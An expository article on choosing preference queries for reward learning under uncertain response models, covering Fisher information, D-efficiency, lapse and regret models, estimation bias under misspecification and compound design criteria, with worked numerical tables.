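# Choosing preference queries when the model of how people answer is uncertain

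## How preference queries are chosen and how their efficiency is measured

A preference query shows a person two or more options and asks which one they prefer. Developers of learning systems use the answers to infer a reward function, a formula that scores how good an option is, when nobody can write the formula down but most people can recognise the better of two examples. In robotics, the options are often two movements of the same arm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers of language models ask people to compare two replies to a prompt. Market researchers have long used choice experiments, which ask people to compare products in the same way.

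Answers take people's time, and a choice between two options yields at most one bit of information, so it matters which queries the system asks. Statisticians call the set of queries, and how often each one appears, a design. In an adaptive design, the system picks each query after seeing the earlier answers. Whether or not the design is adaptive, the system needs a response model to judge a query before anyone has answered it. A response model is a formula for the probability of each answer, given the person's reward function.

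### The logistic response model

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee over a cluttered table. Four features of a movement matter to the simulated user: distance from the laptop, height above the table, distance from the person and how upright the cup stays. The reward of a movement is a weighted sum of its features, so learning the reward means learning the weights. If w is the list of weights and x is the feature difference (option A's features minus option B's), the reward gap between the two options is w·x, the sum of each weight times its feature difference.

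A linear reward can still be flexible, because its features can come from a neural network. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe reward models for language that apply a single layer of weights to a network's internal representation of a reply, which is 4,096 numbers long in one common model.

The usual response model turns the reward gap into a probability with the logistic function:

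p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·x))

Here p is the probability that the person picks A. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and roboticists call it the Boltzmann model. With more than two options, the probability of picking each one is its exponentiated reward divided by the sum of all the options' exponentiated rewards. The scale parameter β sets how closely the answers follow the reward. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. With a reward gap of 1, the person picks the better of two options 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

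The formula depends only on the gap between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, and answers can't reveal the absolute level. The scale parameter β and the overall size of the weights enter only as a product, so one of them has to be fixed by convention. Merker and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector at 1 and keep β separate. Below, β is 1 and the weights include the scale, so a large weight means both that a feature matters a lot and that people answer consistently about it.

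### What one comparison is worth

Fisher information measures how precisely answers pin down the weights. For a single comparison the derivation takes a few lines. Code the answer y as 1 if the person picks A and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). The derivative of p with respect to the weights is p(1 − p)x, and after cancellation the derivative of the log-probability is just (y − p)x. Fisher information is the average of that quantity times its own transpose, and since the variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), the result is

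information = p(1 − p) · x xᵀ

where x xᵀ is the table of all products of pairs of entries in x. The information from independent queries adds up. With many answers, the inverse of the sum approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights.

The two factors favor different queries. The first is largest, at one quarter, when the person is equally likely to pick either option, while the second grows with the difference between the options. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a lopsided query to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result gives little information about either player's strength.

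With one feature and one weight, the curve x²p(1 − p) describes the trade-off. Suppose the true weight is 1, so the reward gap equals x. The last column below gives the number of queries needed to match the precision of 100 queries at the best value of x.

| Feature difference x | Better option chosen | Information x²p(1 − p) | Share of the maximum | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 0.13 | about 750 |
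| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.45 | 223 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.283 | 0.64 | 155 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.089 | 0.20 | 495 |

The peak lies near x = 2.4, so the best question is one the person answers "correctly" eleven times out of twelve. One hundred queries there give the estimated weight a standard error of about 0.15. Two simple selection rules that Shen and colleagues review both choose poorly in this small case. Picking the comparison whose predicted answer is closest to fifty-fifty would drive x toward zero, where the options are identical and the answer carries no information about the weight. Picking the comparison with the largest predicted reward gap would push x past the largest value in the table.

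### Several weights: D-optimality and D-efficiency

With several weights, the information is a matrix, and comparing designs requires reducing it to one number. The most common choice is the determinant. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant, which amounts to minimising the volume of the joint confidence region for the weights. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that the D-optimal design stays the same when the features are re-expressed in other units or other linear combinations. Most other criteria lack that property.

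For k weights, the D-efficiency of a design is

(determinant for the design / determinant for the best design)^(1/k)

with both determinants computed per query and under the same response model. The root is there to make the number mean something in queries. Asking every query twice doubles the information matrix, which multiplies its determinant by 2ᵏ and the k-th root by 2. A design with efficiency E therefore needs 1/E times as many queries as the best design to reach the same precision. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, give the standard reading: at 50% efficiency an experimenter needs twice as many trials. With two weights, a determinant at a quarter of the best value already means an efficiency of 0.5. In the one-weight case the root disappears and the efficiency is simply the fourth column of the table.

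Researchers who run choice experiments usually report the inverse quantity, the D-error, which is the determinant of the estimates' covariance matrix raised to the power 1/k. A lower D-error is better. For a given number of answers, a design's D-efficiency is the lowest attainable D-error divided by the design's own.

With several features, some queries have no counterpart in the one-feature case. Suppose there are two features, both with weight 1, and option A beats B by 3 on the first and loses by 3 on the second. The reward gap is zero, so the person picks each option half the time, but the answer is still informative because the feature difference is large. The answer depends only on the difference between the two weights, so it gives no information about their sum. The determinant stays at zero until the design includes a second query whose answer depends on the sum. In general, estimating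 k weights takes at least k different comparisons.

Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, used such trade-offs to rearrange the attribute levels in five choice designs so that the options in each question were closer in overall appeal. This cut the number of respondents needed for a given error by 10–50%. Such balance helps when the features still differ widely, but in the one-weight example it would make the questions far less informative.

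### Expected information gain

Roboticists mostly score queries with a different quantity. The system keeps a probability distribution over the weights, and the expected information gain of a query is the mutual information between the coming answer and the weights, which is the average amount by which the answer will reduce the entropy of that distribution. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, rewrite it in a form that is easier to think with:

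gain = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty about the answer if the weights were known)

The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the noise in the person's answers that would remain even if the system knew the reward function perfectly. Two identical options score one bit on each term, so the gain is zero. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical options is among the queries scored highest by volume removal, an earlier rule for choosing queries, and proposed this criterion to replace it. In their example, a robot learning how fast to move asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the range of possible speeds in half, but the two options are too close for anyone to answer reliably.

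Researchers still use mutual information to choose queries. In their October 2026 work, Merker and colleagues compute each query's information gain from a set of sampled weight vectors and ask the query with the highest gain.

When observations depend linearly on the weights and the prior and noise are Gaussian, the expected information gain equals half the drop in the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, as *Optimal experimental design* shows. Maximising the gain then picks the same design as maximising the determinant of the information matrix, with the prior's information included. Yes-or-no answers are neither linear nor Gaussian, so for preference queries the two criteria agree only approximately. The agreement improves as answers accumulate, since, as *Properties of using Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments* (2020) notes, the D-optimality objective can be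 derived as an asymptotic approximation to expected information gain.

Early on, information gain and Fisher information can rank queries very differently. In the single-weight example, if the system knows only that the weight is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, a query at x = 2.4 gains 0.59 bits and one at x = 5 gains 0.94 bits. The gain keeps rising toward one bit as the options move further apart, because only the sign is unknown. But the Fisher information of the query at x = 5, computed at a weight of 1, is only about 38% of that of the query at x = 2.4. Later, once the sign is settled and the remaining uncertainty is a narrow spread around 1, a query gains roughly ½ log₂(1 + I/T) bits, where I is the query's Fisher information and T is the total collected so far. The best query is then again the one near x = 2.4. After ten such queries, an eleventh adds about 0.07 bits.

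### What the designer does not know

The 2.4 in the example assumed a weight of 1. For a weight w, the best feature difference is 2.4/w, but w is what the queries are meant to estimate. Statisticians call a design locally optimal when it is best only for one assumed value of the parameters. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) uses this concept to study optimal comparisons under the logistic model.

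Overestimating how noisy people's answers are loses more efficiency than underestimating it, because it leads to questions with obvious answers. A designer who assumes a weight of 1 asks at x = 2.4. The efficiency is 0.58 if the true weight is 0.5, meaning answers are noisier than assumed, and 0.42 if it is 2. At a true weight of 3, the efficiency drops to 0.09, and the designer uses about eleven times as many queries as necessary. Atkinson and Woods find the same asymmetry in a model with both an intercept and a slope, where the best design points are at predictor values of −1.54 and 1.54. A design built for a slope of 0.5 has an efficiency of 5.7% when the true slope is 2, while one built for a slope of 2 has an efficiency of 41.5% when the true slope is 0.5.

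Uncertainty about parameter values is the best understood kind, and an adaptive design reduces it by repeatedly estimating the weights and asking the query that looks best under the current estimate. A poor starting estimate still wastes early questions. In Merker and colleagues' setting, the prior comes from demonstrations in which the person neglected some features, so it can assign high confidence to wrong weights for those features. Flattening the prior for the neglected features and shrinking the weights of irrelevant ones toward zero improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% in simulations with few queries. Huber and Zwerina's balanced designs kept a substantial part of their advantage even when the guesses about the weights were badly wrong.

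The factor p(1 − p) is specific to the logistic model, and a different curve gives a different factor. Under the probit model, which uses the cumulative normal curve instead, the best one-weight query is one where people choose the better option 94% of the time. That shift is small, but other departures from the logistic model are larger. Re-estimating the weights does not correct them, because the same model is used both to choose the question and to interpret the answer.

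A locally optimal design also makes the error hard to detect. Atkinson and Woods note that designs with only as many distinct points as parameters provide no way to check the model. In the one-weight example, every query is at x = 2.4, so the data reduce to a single proportion, 92%. A logistic responder with weight 1 would produce that proportion, but so would someone with weight 1.36 who answers a tenth of the questions at random. Ten thousand more answers at 2.4 would shrink the error bar around the estimated weight of 1 but would not distinguish between the two.

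If the designer can write down the plausible formulas for how people answer, they can treat the correct formula as another unknown, give each candidate a probability, and update those probabilities with each answer. *Optimal experimental design* gives the expected information gain about which model is right, rather than about the weights, but requires the true model to be on the list. People may not answer according to any of the listed formulas. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the true answer probabilities, and a whole list is misspecified when this is true of every model on it. The probabilities over the list still add up to one in that case, so a high probability for one model doesn't show that it is correct.

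D-efficiency can be used to measure how many extra queries are needed to guard against a wrong response model. Suppose guarding against other formulas lowers a design's efficiency under the logistic model to 0.8. If respondents do follow the logistic model, the designer needs 25 extra queries for every hundred. Whether the protection is worth those queries depends on how much efficiency the unguarded design would have lost if respondents didn't follow the logistic model.

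## Listing the plausible response models and measuring the loss from a wrong one

The designer finds out how badly an ordinary design does when people's answers don't follow the logistic model by listing the other formulas the answers might follow and computing the design's efficiency under each.

### Rival formulas for two options

With Φ for the cumulative normal curve, the probit model is

p = Φ(w·x / s)

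Graßhoff, Großmann and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities*, derive the probit model by assuming that the appeal of each attribute includes a normally distributed random part and that people pick the option with the higher total. The difference between two totals is then also normal, with standard deviation s. If the true curve is probit, using the logistic model's best query, where 92% of people choose the better option, still gives an efficiency of 0.97.

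People also answer some questions without weighing the options at all. Researchers who study perception call these answers lapses. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* attributes them to inattention, blinks and finger errors, and puts their probability below 5%. If a share λ of the answers are coin flips, then

p = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−w·x))

*Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* describes the effect of lapses, or inattentive answers, as a vertical compression of the response curve. *Psychophysical measurements in children* notes that at a lapse rate of 5%, the curve levels off at 97.5% correct, however easy the question. Nobody can remove the lapses from the data afterwards, because an inattentive answer looks the same as an attentive one.

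The scale parameter β may also differ from what the designer assumed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that halving β has the same effect as halving every reward gap, so accuracy on a pair that people got right 90% of the time falls to 75%. If β is the same for every query, a wrong value only rescales the weights. The logistic formula fails when β varies from query to query, because one weight vector generally can't reproduce all the answer probabilities. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes this kind of variation, with β depending on how reliable each piece of feedback is likely to be.

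Under the logistic model, two pairs with the same reward gap get the same answer probabilities, no matter how much the options have in common. That is doubtful. If two apartments differ only in rent, a person can ignore everything else about them. Graßhoff and colleagues' second model captures this by letting the random part of an attribute cancel when both options have the same level of it. With d the number of attributes that differ, and σ₀ the standard deviation of the random part for one attribute,

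p = Φ(w·x / (σ₀ √(2d)))

If σ₀√2 and the reward gap are both 1, people choose the better option 84% of the time when the gap comes from one attribute and 69% of the time when it is spread over four.

This assumption strongly affects which queries are worth asking. With K attributes that have equally many levels, and people who are close to indifferent, the model with independent random parts gives an efficiency of d/K to a design made of all pairs that differ on d attributes. If there are four attributes, varying one at a time therefore takes four times as many queries as varying all four. In the model where shared levels cancel, the noise falls in proportion to d, and the two designs are equally efficient by Graßhoff and colleagues' formulas.

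Interactions leave the curve alone and change the reward function inside it. With two features f₁ and f₂, the reward becomes

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₁₂f₁f₂

In the coffee-carrying task, for example, height above the table could matter more when the arm is over the laptop. The feature difference x then gets an extra entry, which is the difference between the two options in the product of these two features. A design that never varies this entry separately from the others gives no information about its weight, w₁₂.

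### Random regret and the number of options

The random regret model starts from a different idea of what people do. Chorus (2010), in *A New Model of Random Regret Minimization*, assumes that people anticipate regret whenever an option they turned down beats the chosen one on some attribute, and that they choose so as to keep the total regret low. The piecewise-linear or "pure" version, which van Cranenburgh and Collins (2019), in *New software tools for creating stated choice experimental designs*, use to build designs, has the strongest aversion to regret in this family of models. The regret of option i is

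Rᵢ = Σⱼ Σₘ max(0, wₘ(fⱼₘ − fᵢₘ))

where j runs over the other options, m runs over the attributes, and fᵢₘ is the level of attribute m in option i. The probability of choosing i is exp(−Rᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(−Rⱼ) over all the options. Losses on an attribute count and gains don't, so an excellent score on one attribute can't always make up for a terrible score on another.

With only two options, this model is the logistic model. The probability of picking A depends on R_B − R_A, and with x again standing for A's features minus B's,

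R_B − R_A = Σₘ [max(0, wₘxₘ) − max(0, −wₘxₘ)] = Σₘ wₘxₘ = w·x

The middle step works because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) equals z for every number z. Whatever A gains on an attribute is B's loss, so counting only losses leaves nothing out. Chorus proved the same for his smoother version, which has ln(1 + exp(z)) in place of max(0, z). A system that only asks people to compare two options can therefore leave random regret off its list of response models, because no set of pairwise answers could distinguish it from the logistic model and the best design is the same for both.

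The equivalence no longer holds when there is a third option. Chorus considers three options with scores (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1.5, 1.5) on two equally important attributes. Each option's scores total 3, so the logistic model gives each a third of the choices. In the pure regret model with weights of 1, the middle option has a regret of 1 and the other two have 1.5, which gives the middle option 45%. Chorus's smooth version gives it 37%. Marketing researchers have documented this preference for middle options in many settings and call it the compromise effect. Correlated utilities also matter when there are three options. Suppose a commuter takes a bicycle half the time and a red bus the other half. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the logistic model predicts a third for each vehicle. Graßhoff and colleagues think 50% for the bicycle and 25% for each bus is more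 reasonable, and a probit model can produce those figures.

Ordinary data often can't show which model is right, even with more than two options. Two models can predict choices almost equally well and still give different reward weights. Chorus found that the regret model fitted slightly better on three of four sets of travel choices. For 1,000 shopping trips, the log-likelihoods differed only slightly, at −1,510 and −1,514, but the floor space for groceries mattered about twice as much, relative to the other attributes, under the regret model.

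Different response models can also need different queries. Van Cranenburgh and Collins used software to search for designs for a choice between bus, train and car, each described by its travel time and cost. Under the logistic type of model, designs optimised for that model had an average D-error of 0.229, compared with 0.274 for designs optimised for pure regret. Under the regret model, the regret designs averaged 0.218 and the logistic designs 0.295. Designing for the wrong one of these two models therefore requires about 20% more queries if the logistic model is correct and 35% more if the regret model is.

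### The efficiency table

An efficiency table collects these losses. Each row is a design, each column is a model that may be true, and each entry is the design's D-efficiency under that model. An example with one feature and four models is small enough to do by hand. The four models combine a weight of 1 or 2 with a lapse rate of 0 or 0.1. A lapse rate of 0.1 is at least twice what the perception researchers expect, which makes its effect easy to see.

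For any model of yes-or-no answers, the Fisher information about the weight is the squared slope of p with respect to w, divided by p(1 − p). Write F for the logistic probability 1/(1 + exp(−wx)). Lapses multiply the slope by 1 − λ, so

information = x² · [(1 − λ) F(1 − F)]² / [p(1 − p)]

With λ = 0 this reduces to x²p(1 − p), the formula for the logistic model. The next table applies it to the query at x = 2.4, the best query for a weight of 1 without lapses.

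| True model | Better option chosen at x = 2.4 | Information at x = 2.4 | Best x for this model | Information there | Efficiency of x = 2.4 | Queries to match 100 at the best x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1, no lapses | 91.7% | 0.439 | 2.40 | 0.439 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Weight 1, lapses | 87.5% | 0.248 | 1.96 | 0.270 | 0.92 | 109 |
| Weight 2, no lapses | 99.2% | 0.0466 | 1.20 | 0.110 | 0.42 | 235 |
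| Weight 2, lapses | 94.3% | 0.0057 | 0.98 | 0.067 | 0.08 | about 1,190 |

In the last row, the reward gap is 2 × 2.4 = 4.8, so F = 0.9918 and F(1 − F) = 0.0081. With lapses, p = 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9918 = 0.943, and p(1 − p) = 0.054. The information is 5.76 × (0.9 × 0.0081)² / 0.054, or about 0.0057. The best query for this model yields 0.067, so the ratio is 0.08.

Together, the two errors reduce efficiency far more than their separate effects would suggest. Multiplying 0.92 by 0.42 gives an efficiency of about 0.39, nearly five times the true figure. When the weight is 2 and nobody lapses, people pick the worse option at x = 2.4 less than 1% of the time, and the weight is estimated from how often they do so. With lapses they pick it 5.7% of the time, but seven out of eight of those answers come from lapses and don't depend on the weight.

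Repeating the calculation for the best query under each of the other models fills in the whole table.

| Design | Weight 1, no lapses | Weight 1, lapses | Weight 2, no lapses | Weight 2, lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All queries at x = 2.40 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| All queries at x = 1.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| All queries at x = 1.20 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| All queries at x = 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

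Every row has a weak entry in at least one column, so choosing a row means deciding how much each column matters. Efficiencies are only comparable within a column, since each column has its own best design. Lapses also make the answers themselves less informative. At a weight of 1, the best attainable information falls from 0.439 to 0.270, so even the ideal design needs 63% more queries. The table doesn't show this increase.

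One example gives someone listing models with limited time a reason to think harder about the features, and whether they interact, than about the exact shape of the response curve. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models with Several Variables and Model Uncertainty* (Woods, Lewis and colleagues, 2006) calculates efficiencies for a two-variable experiment in which both the curve and the presence of an interaction were uncertain. The possible curves were the probit and the complementary log-log, which is asymmetric. Choosing the wrong curve still gave an efficiency of at least 0.97, as long as the designer was right about the interaction. Designing for an interaction that wasn't there gave an efficiency between 0.11 and 0.34. Leaving out an interaction that was there gave an efficiency of zero, because those designs couldn't estimate it. The asymmetric curve wouldn't suit preference pairs, where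 swapping A and B has to swap the probabilities.

### From four columns to ten thousand

Four columns are too few when there are several weights and each could lie anywhere in a range. Woods and colleagues instead draw a random sample of 10,000 parameter vectors from the plausible region. For each vector, they search for the locally optimal design and compute the efficiency of the design under test. They then look at the whole distribution of efficiencies.

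They tried this on a standard factorial design for a crystallography experiment with four variables. The design sets every variable to its lowest or highest value, runs all 16 combinations and repeats each three times. Experimenters like it because it needs no guesses about the parameters. In a region where each coefficient could vary over a range of 6 units, its median efficiency was 0.43, and for some parameter values its efficiency was close to zero. Shrinking the ranges to 2 units around the same centre raised the median only to 0.48, but raised the minimum to 0.16. In a third region, as large as the first but centred on bigger coefficients, the median fell to 0.07 and the highest efficiency in the sample was 0.28. At that median, the design would need about 14 times as many runs as the best design to do as well. With coefficients that large, the extreme settings mostly produce outcomes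 that are nearly certain, which is the same problem as asking x = 2.4 of someone with a weight of 3.

A natural alternative is the design that is locally optimal for the midpoint of the ranges. It did very well in the small region, with a median of 0.83. In the large region with the same centre, its median was 0.40, slightly below the factorial design's, although its worst case was better. Woods and colleagues therefore recommend the midpoint design when the ranges are narrow and a more careful approach when they are wide.

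The same procedure works for preference queries. The designer draws weight vectors from the prior, pairs each with a response model, and records the efficiencies. The low end of the distribution deserves as much attention as the median, because there is only one true parameter vector and the design could be inefficient for it.

### What efficiency leaves out: bias

An efficiency of 0.92 in the "weight 1, lapses" column assumes that the analyst fits a model with the correct lapse rate. Efficiency measures the variance of the estimate under the right model. If the analyst fits the plain logistic model instead, the estimate is also biased, and more data doesn't remove the bias. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* warns that errors in yes-or-no data can cause pronounced bias, whereas some well-known kinds of measurement error cause none.

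It's possible to work out where the estimate ends up. Suppose the design asks query i a share ξᵢ of the time, people truly pick A with probability pᵢ, and the fitted model predicts qᵢ(w). Maximum likelihood picks the w with the highest average log-probability of the answers. As answers accumulate, that average approaches

Σᵢ ξᵢ [pᵢ log qᵢ(w) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ(w))]

Lecture notes from Stanford University give the next step. Subtracting this expression from the same expression with pᵢ in place of qᵢ changes nothing about which w is best, since the added term doesn't contain w. The difference is a weighted sum of Kullback-Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. So the fit converges to the weights that minimise

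Σᵢ ξᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ(w))

For the logistic model, setting the derivative to zero gives

Σᵢ ξᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ(w)) xᵢ = 0

If the model is right, the true weights make every bracket zero, whatever the shares ξᵢ are. If it's wrong, the brackets can't all be zero, and the shares determine how much each query's error counts in the solution, so the estimate depends on which questions the system asked.

In one example, a person with a true weight of 1 lapses on a tenth of the questions, and we fit the plain logistic model to an unlimited number of their answers.

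| All queries at | Better option chosen | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 61% | 0.90 |
| x = 1 | 71% | 0.89 |
| x = 2.4 | 88% | 0.81 |
| x = 4 | 93% | 0.66 |
| x = 6 | 95% | 0.48 |

Half the queries at 2.4 and half at 6 give a fitted weight of 0.60. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) bases a definition on this dependence, calling a fitted quantity well specified if its target does not depend on where the observations fall. The companion paper, *Models as Approximations I* (2014), adds that a wrong model can look nearly right over a narrow range. Someone who asked questions only between x = 0.5 and x = 1 would see the fitted weight move by about 0.01 and have no reason to suspect the model.

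At x = 2.4, the fitted weight is too low by 0.19, and its standard error after n answers is about 1.26/√n, so the bias exceeds the standard error after only 45 answers. At x = 1.2, the bias is only 0.12, but the standard error is about 50% larger than at x = 2.4. After 100 answers, the typical error, counting both bias and variance, is about 0.23 for either query. After 1,000 answers, it is 0.19 at x = 2.4 and 0.14 at x = 1.2, even though x = 2.4 ranks above x = 1.2 in both weight-1 columns of the efficiency table.

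The shrinkage depends on the size of the reward gaps, which may differ between features. The learned reward function would still rank options correctly if every weight shrank by the same factor, but uneven shrinkage can change the ranking. Suppose two features both have a true weight of 1, and the system has tested the first only with differences of 1 and the second only with differences of 6. The fitted weights are 0.89 and 0.48. The person would prefer a gain of 1.5 on the second feature to a gain of 1 on the first, but the learned reward function ranks them in the opposite order.

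Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, found the same kind of reversal in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In this case the answers do follow the logistic formula, but the reward function is too restricted. In their example, three replies have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, but the method can only represent rewards that are approximately of the form (α, −α, 0). If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third replies, the fit puts α near 1 and ranks the first reply above the second, which is the best. If most comparisons are between the first and second replies, α is near −0.5 and the best reply ranks first. The two fits differ only in the mix of comparisons, so even unlimited data with the same mix would change neither ranking.

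An adaptive system itself changes the mix of comparisons. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that stand in for human annotators but don't quite share their preferences. The judge's errors may cancel out over the whole pool of comparisons but not over the ones the selection rule picks, in which case the fitted reward moves away from what people want.

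One remedy is to fit a larger model that includes the suspected error. This removes the bias if the addition is right, but the extra parameter uses up some of the information. Du and colleagues write the information left for the reward weights as

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

where A is the information about the weights if the extra parameters were known, D is the information about those extra parameters, and C measures how far the two have similar effects on the answers. In the lapse example, asking everything at x = 2.4 leaves nothing, because the weight and the lapse rate can't be told apart there. Half the queries at 2.4 and half at 6 leave 0.082 per query, compared with 0.248 at x = 2.4 when the lapse rate is known, so estimating the lapse rate as well takes about three times as many queries. Below roughly 300 answers, the plain logistic fit at x = 2.4 has the smaller typical error despite its bias,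 and above that the larger model does better. A better split between the two queries would lower the threshold somewhat.

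## Designing for a weighted average of candidate models

A designer can weight each model, and so each column of the efficiency table, by how much it matters, combine a design's performance under all the models into one score, and search for the design with the highest score. Statisticians call such a score a compound criterion. Läuter studied these criteria for linear models in 1974. In 2006 Woods and colleagues applied the idea to yes-or-no answers when the response curve, the terms inside it and the parameter values were all uncertain.

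### The compound criterion

Let s run over the models on the list, where a model is a response curve together with a set of features and particular parameter values. Model s has kₛ parameters and a model weight πₛ, and the model weights add up to one. Write Mₛ(ξ) for the information matrix of design ξ under model s. The best design maximises

Φ(ξ) = Σₛ πₛ · log det Mₛ(ξ) / kₛ

Dividing by kₛ makes models with different numbers of parameters comparable, as the k-th root does in the D-efficiency. Without it, a model with twelve parameters would count for more than a model with nine.

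The logarithm saves a great deal of computing. With ξₛ* for the best design under model s, the log of the D-efficiency is a subtraction:

log efficiency = log det Mₛ(ξ) / kₛ − log det Mₛ(ξₛ*) / kₛ

The last term doesn't contain ξ, so it doesn't affect which design is best. Maximising Φ therefore also maximises the weighted geometric mean of the efficiencies, without having to find ξₛ* for any of the models. An ordinary average of the efficiencies does require each ξₛ*, because each determinant has a different divisor inside the sum. With 10,000 parameter vectors, that would mean 10,000 preliminary searches. Woods and colleagues tried both criteria and found that the resulting designs performed similarly.

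The two averages do differ when a design can't estimate one of the models at all. That model's efficiency is then zero, which makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other efficiencies are, so the compound criterion never selects such a design. The ordinary average can still be highest for such a design if its efficiencies for the other models are high enough.

### The four-model example

The running example has four candidate models, each combining a reward weight of 1 or 2 with a lapse rate of 0 or 0.1. With equal model weights, exp(Φ) is proportional to the geometric mean of the four efficiencies, which gives the last column below.

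| Design | Weight 1, no lapses | Weight 1, lapses | Weight 2, no lapses | Weight 2, lapses | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All queries at x = 2.40 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| All queries at x = 1.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| All queries at x = 1.40 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| All queries at x = 1.20 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| All queries at x = 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

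The score peaks at x = 1.38, which isn't the best query for any of the four models. At x = 1.4, the designer needs 141, 119, 104 or 133 queries to match 100 of the best queries for the true model, depending on which model that is. The worst case is 141 queries, compared with about 1,190 at x = 2.4.

If people answer logistically with a weight of 1, the protection requires 41 extra queries per hundred, mostly because the designer doesn't know the reward weight. If the designer knew that the weight was 1 and doubted only the lapse rate, the best query would be near x = 2.2, with efficiencies of 0.99 and 0.98. An adaptive system moves toward this situation as it learns the weight, so a compromise is least efficient at the start.

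Mixing several values of x might do better than asking every query at one value. *Continuous Optimal Designs For Generalised Linear Models Under Model Uncertainty*, by Woods and Lewis, proves a theorem that can be used to check whether a design is optimal without trying every mixture. In the one-weight case with equal model weights, the test divides a candidate query's information under each model by the current design's information per query under that model, then averages these ratios over the models. The design is optimal if this average is at most 1 for every candidate. For the design at x = 1.38, the average is below 1 at every other x (0.98 at 1.2, 0.96 at 1.7 and 0.77 at 2.4, for example), so no mixture improves the score.

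That result depends on treating the lapse rate as known within each model. If the analyst also has to estimate the lapse rate, a single value of x isn't enough, and the compound criterion would require at least two.

The criterion also leaves out bias, though in this example the compromise happens to reduce it. Suppose a person has a weight of 2 and lapses on a tenth of the questions, and the analyst fits the plain logistic model. With unlimited data, the fitted weight is 1.17 if all the queries are at x = 2.4 and 1.56, much closer to the true weight, if they are at x = 1.4.

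### What goes wrong when raw D-errors are averaged

Researchers who design choice experiments have mostly used a different average. Rose, Scarpa and Bliemer (2008), in *Incorporating model uncertainty into the generation of efficient stated choice experiments*, took a model-averaging approach to doubt about which kind of utility model the analyst would end up fitting. Van Cranenburgh, Rose and Chorus (2018), in *On the robustness of efficient experimental designs towards the underlying decision rule*, found that designs for utility models can be highly inefficient when people minimise regret, and the other way round, and proposed averaging over the two decision rules. The designer minimises

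Σₛ πₛ · D-errorₛ(ξ)

Without the logarithm, cutting a D-error of 0.08 by a tenth improves the score twice as much as cutting a D-error of 0.04 by a tenth, although both save the same share of queries. The model with the largest errors therefore gets more influence than its weight alone would give it.

In the four-model example, the D-error is one divided by the information. Its lowest possible value is 2.3 for a weight of 1 without lapses and 9.1 for a weight of 2 without lapses. The ratio is exactly four because doubling the weight doubles the standard error at the same relative precision. Minimising the equal-weight average of the raw D-errors moves the best query from 1.38 to about 1.18, where the two models with a weight of 2 contribute 73% of the total. The efficiency for a weight of 1 without lapses falls from 0.70 to 0.57.

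This answer depends on the units. If the analyst measures errors in proportion to the reward weight, the same averaging method gives x = 1.36. The logarithmic criterion gives 1.38 in both cases, because changing the units only adds a constant to each model's term.

Van Cranenburgh and Collins point out that equal model weights don't guarantee equal contributions. One of their designs, with ten questions of three options each, was optimised for utility and regret with model weights of one half. Its D-error is 0.088 under the utility model and 0.039 under the regret model, so the utility model supplies 69% of the score. The difference comes from a convention about scale. With three options, estimated regret weights are typically about two-thirds the size of utility weights, and the software shrinks them by that factor. Multiplying 0.088 by (2/3)² gives 0.039. The design is therefore equally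 precise under both models in relative terms, but the same percentage improvement lowers the average more if it is made under the utility model. Van Cranenburgh and Collins suggest rescaling the model weights repeatedly during the search, but averaging the logarithms of the D-errors would remove the problem in one step.

### Searching for the design

With several features there is no formula for the best compromise, so software searches for it. An exchange algorithm starts with a random set of queries, tries replacing one query at a time with each candidate from a pool, and keeps a replacement if it raises the score. It stops when no replacement raises the score. A coordinate-exchange algorithm works the same way but changes one feature of one option at a time.

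For preference queries with two options, each trial is cheap. Adding a query with feature difference x multiplies the determinant under model s by 1 + cₛ xᵀMₛ⁻¹x, where cₛ is the squared slope of the response curve at that query's reward gap, divided by p(1 − p). The compound score therefore rises by

Σₛ (πₛ / kₛ) · log(1 + cₛ xᵀMₛ⁻¹x)

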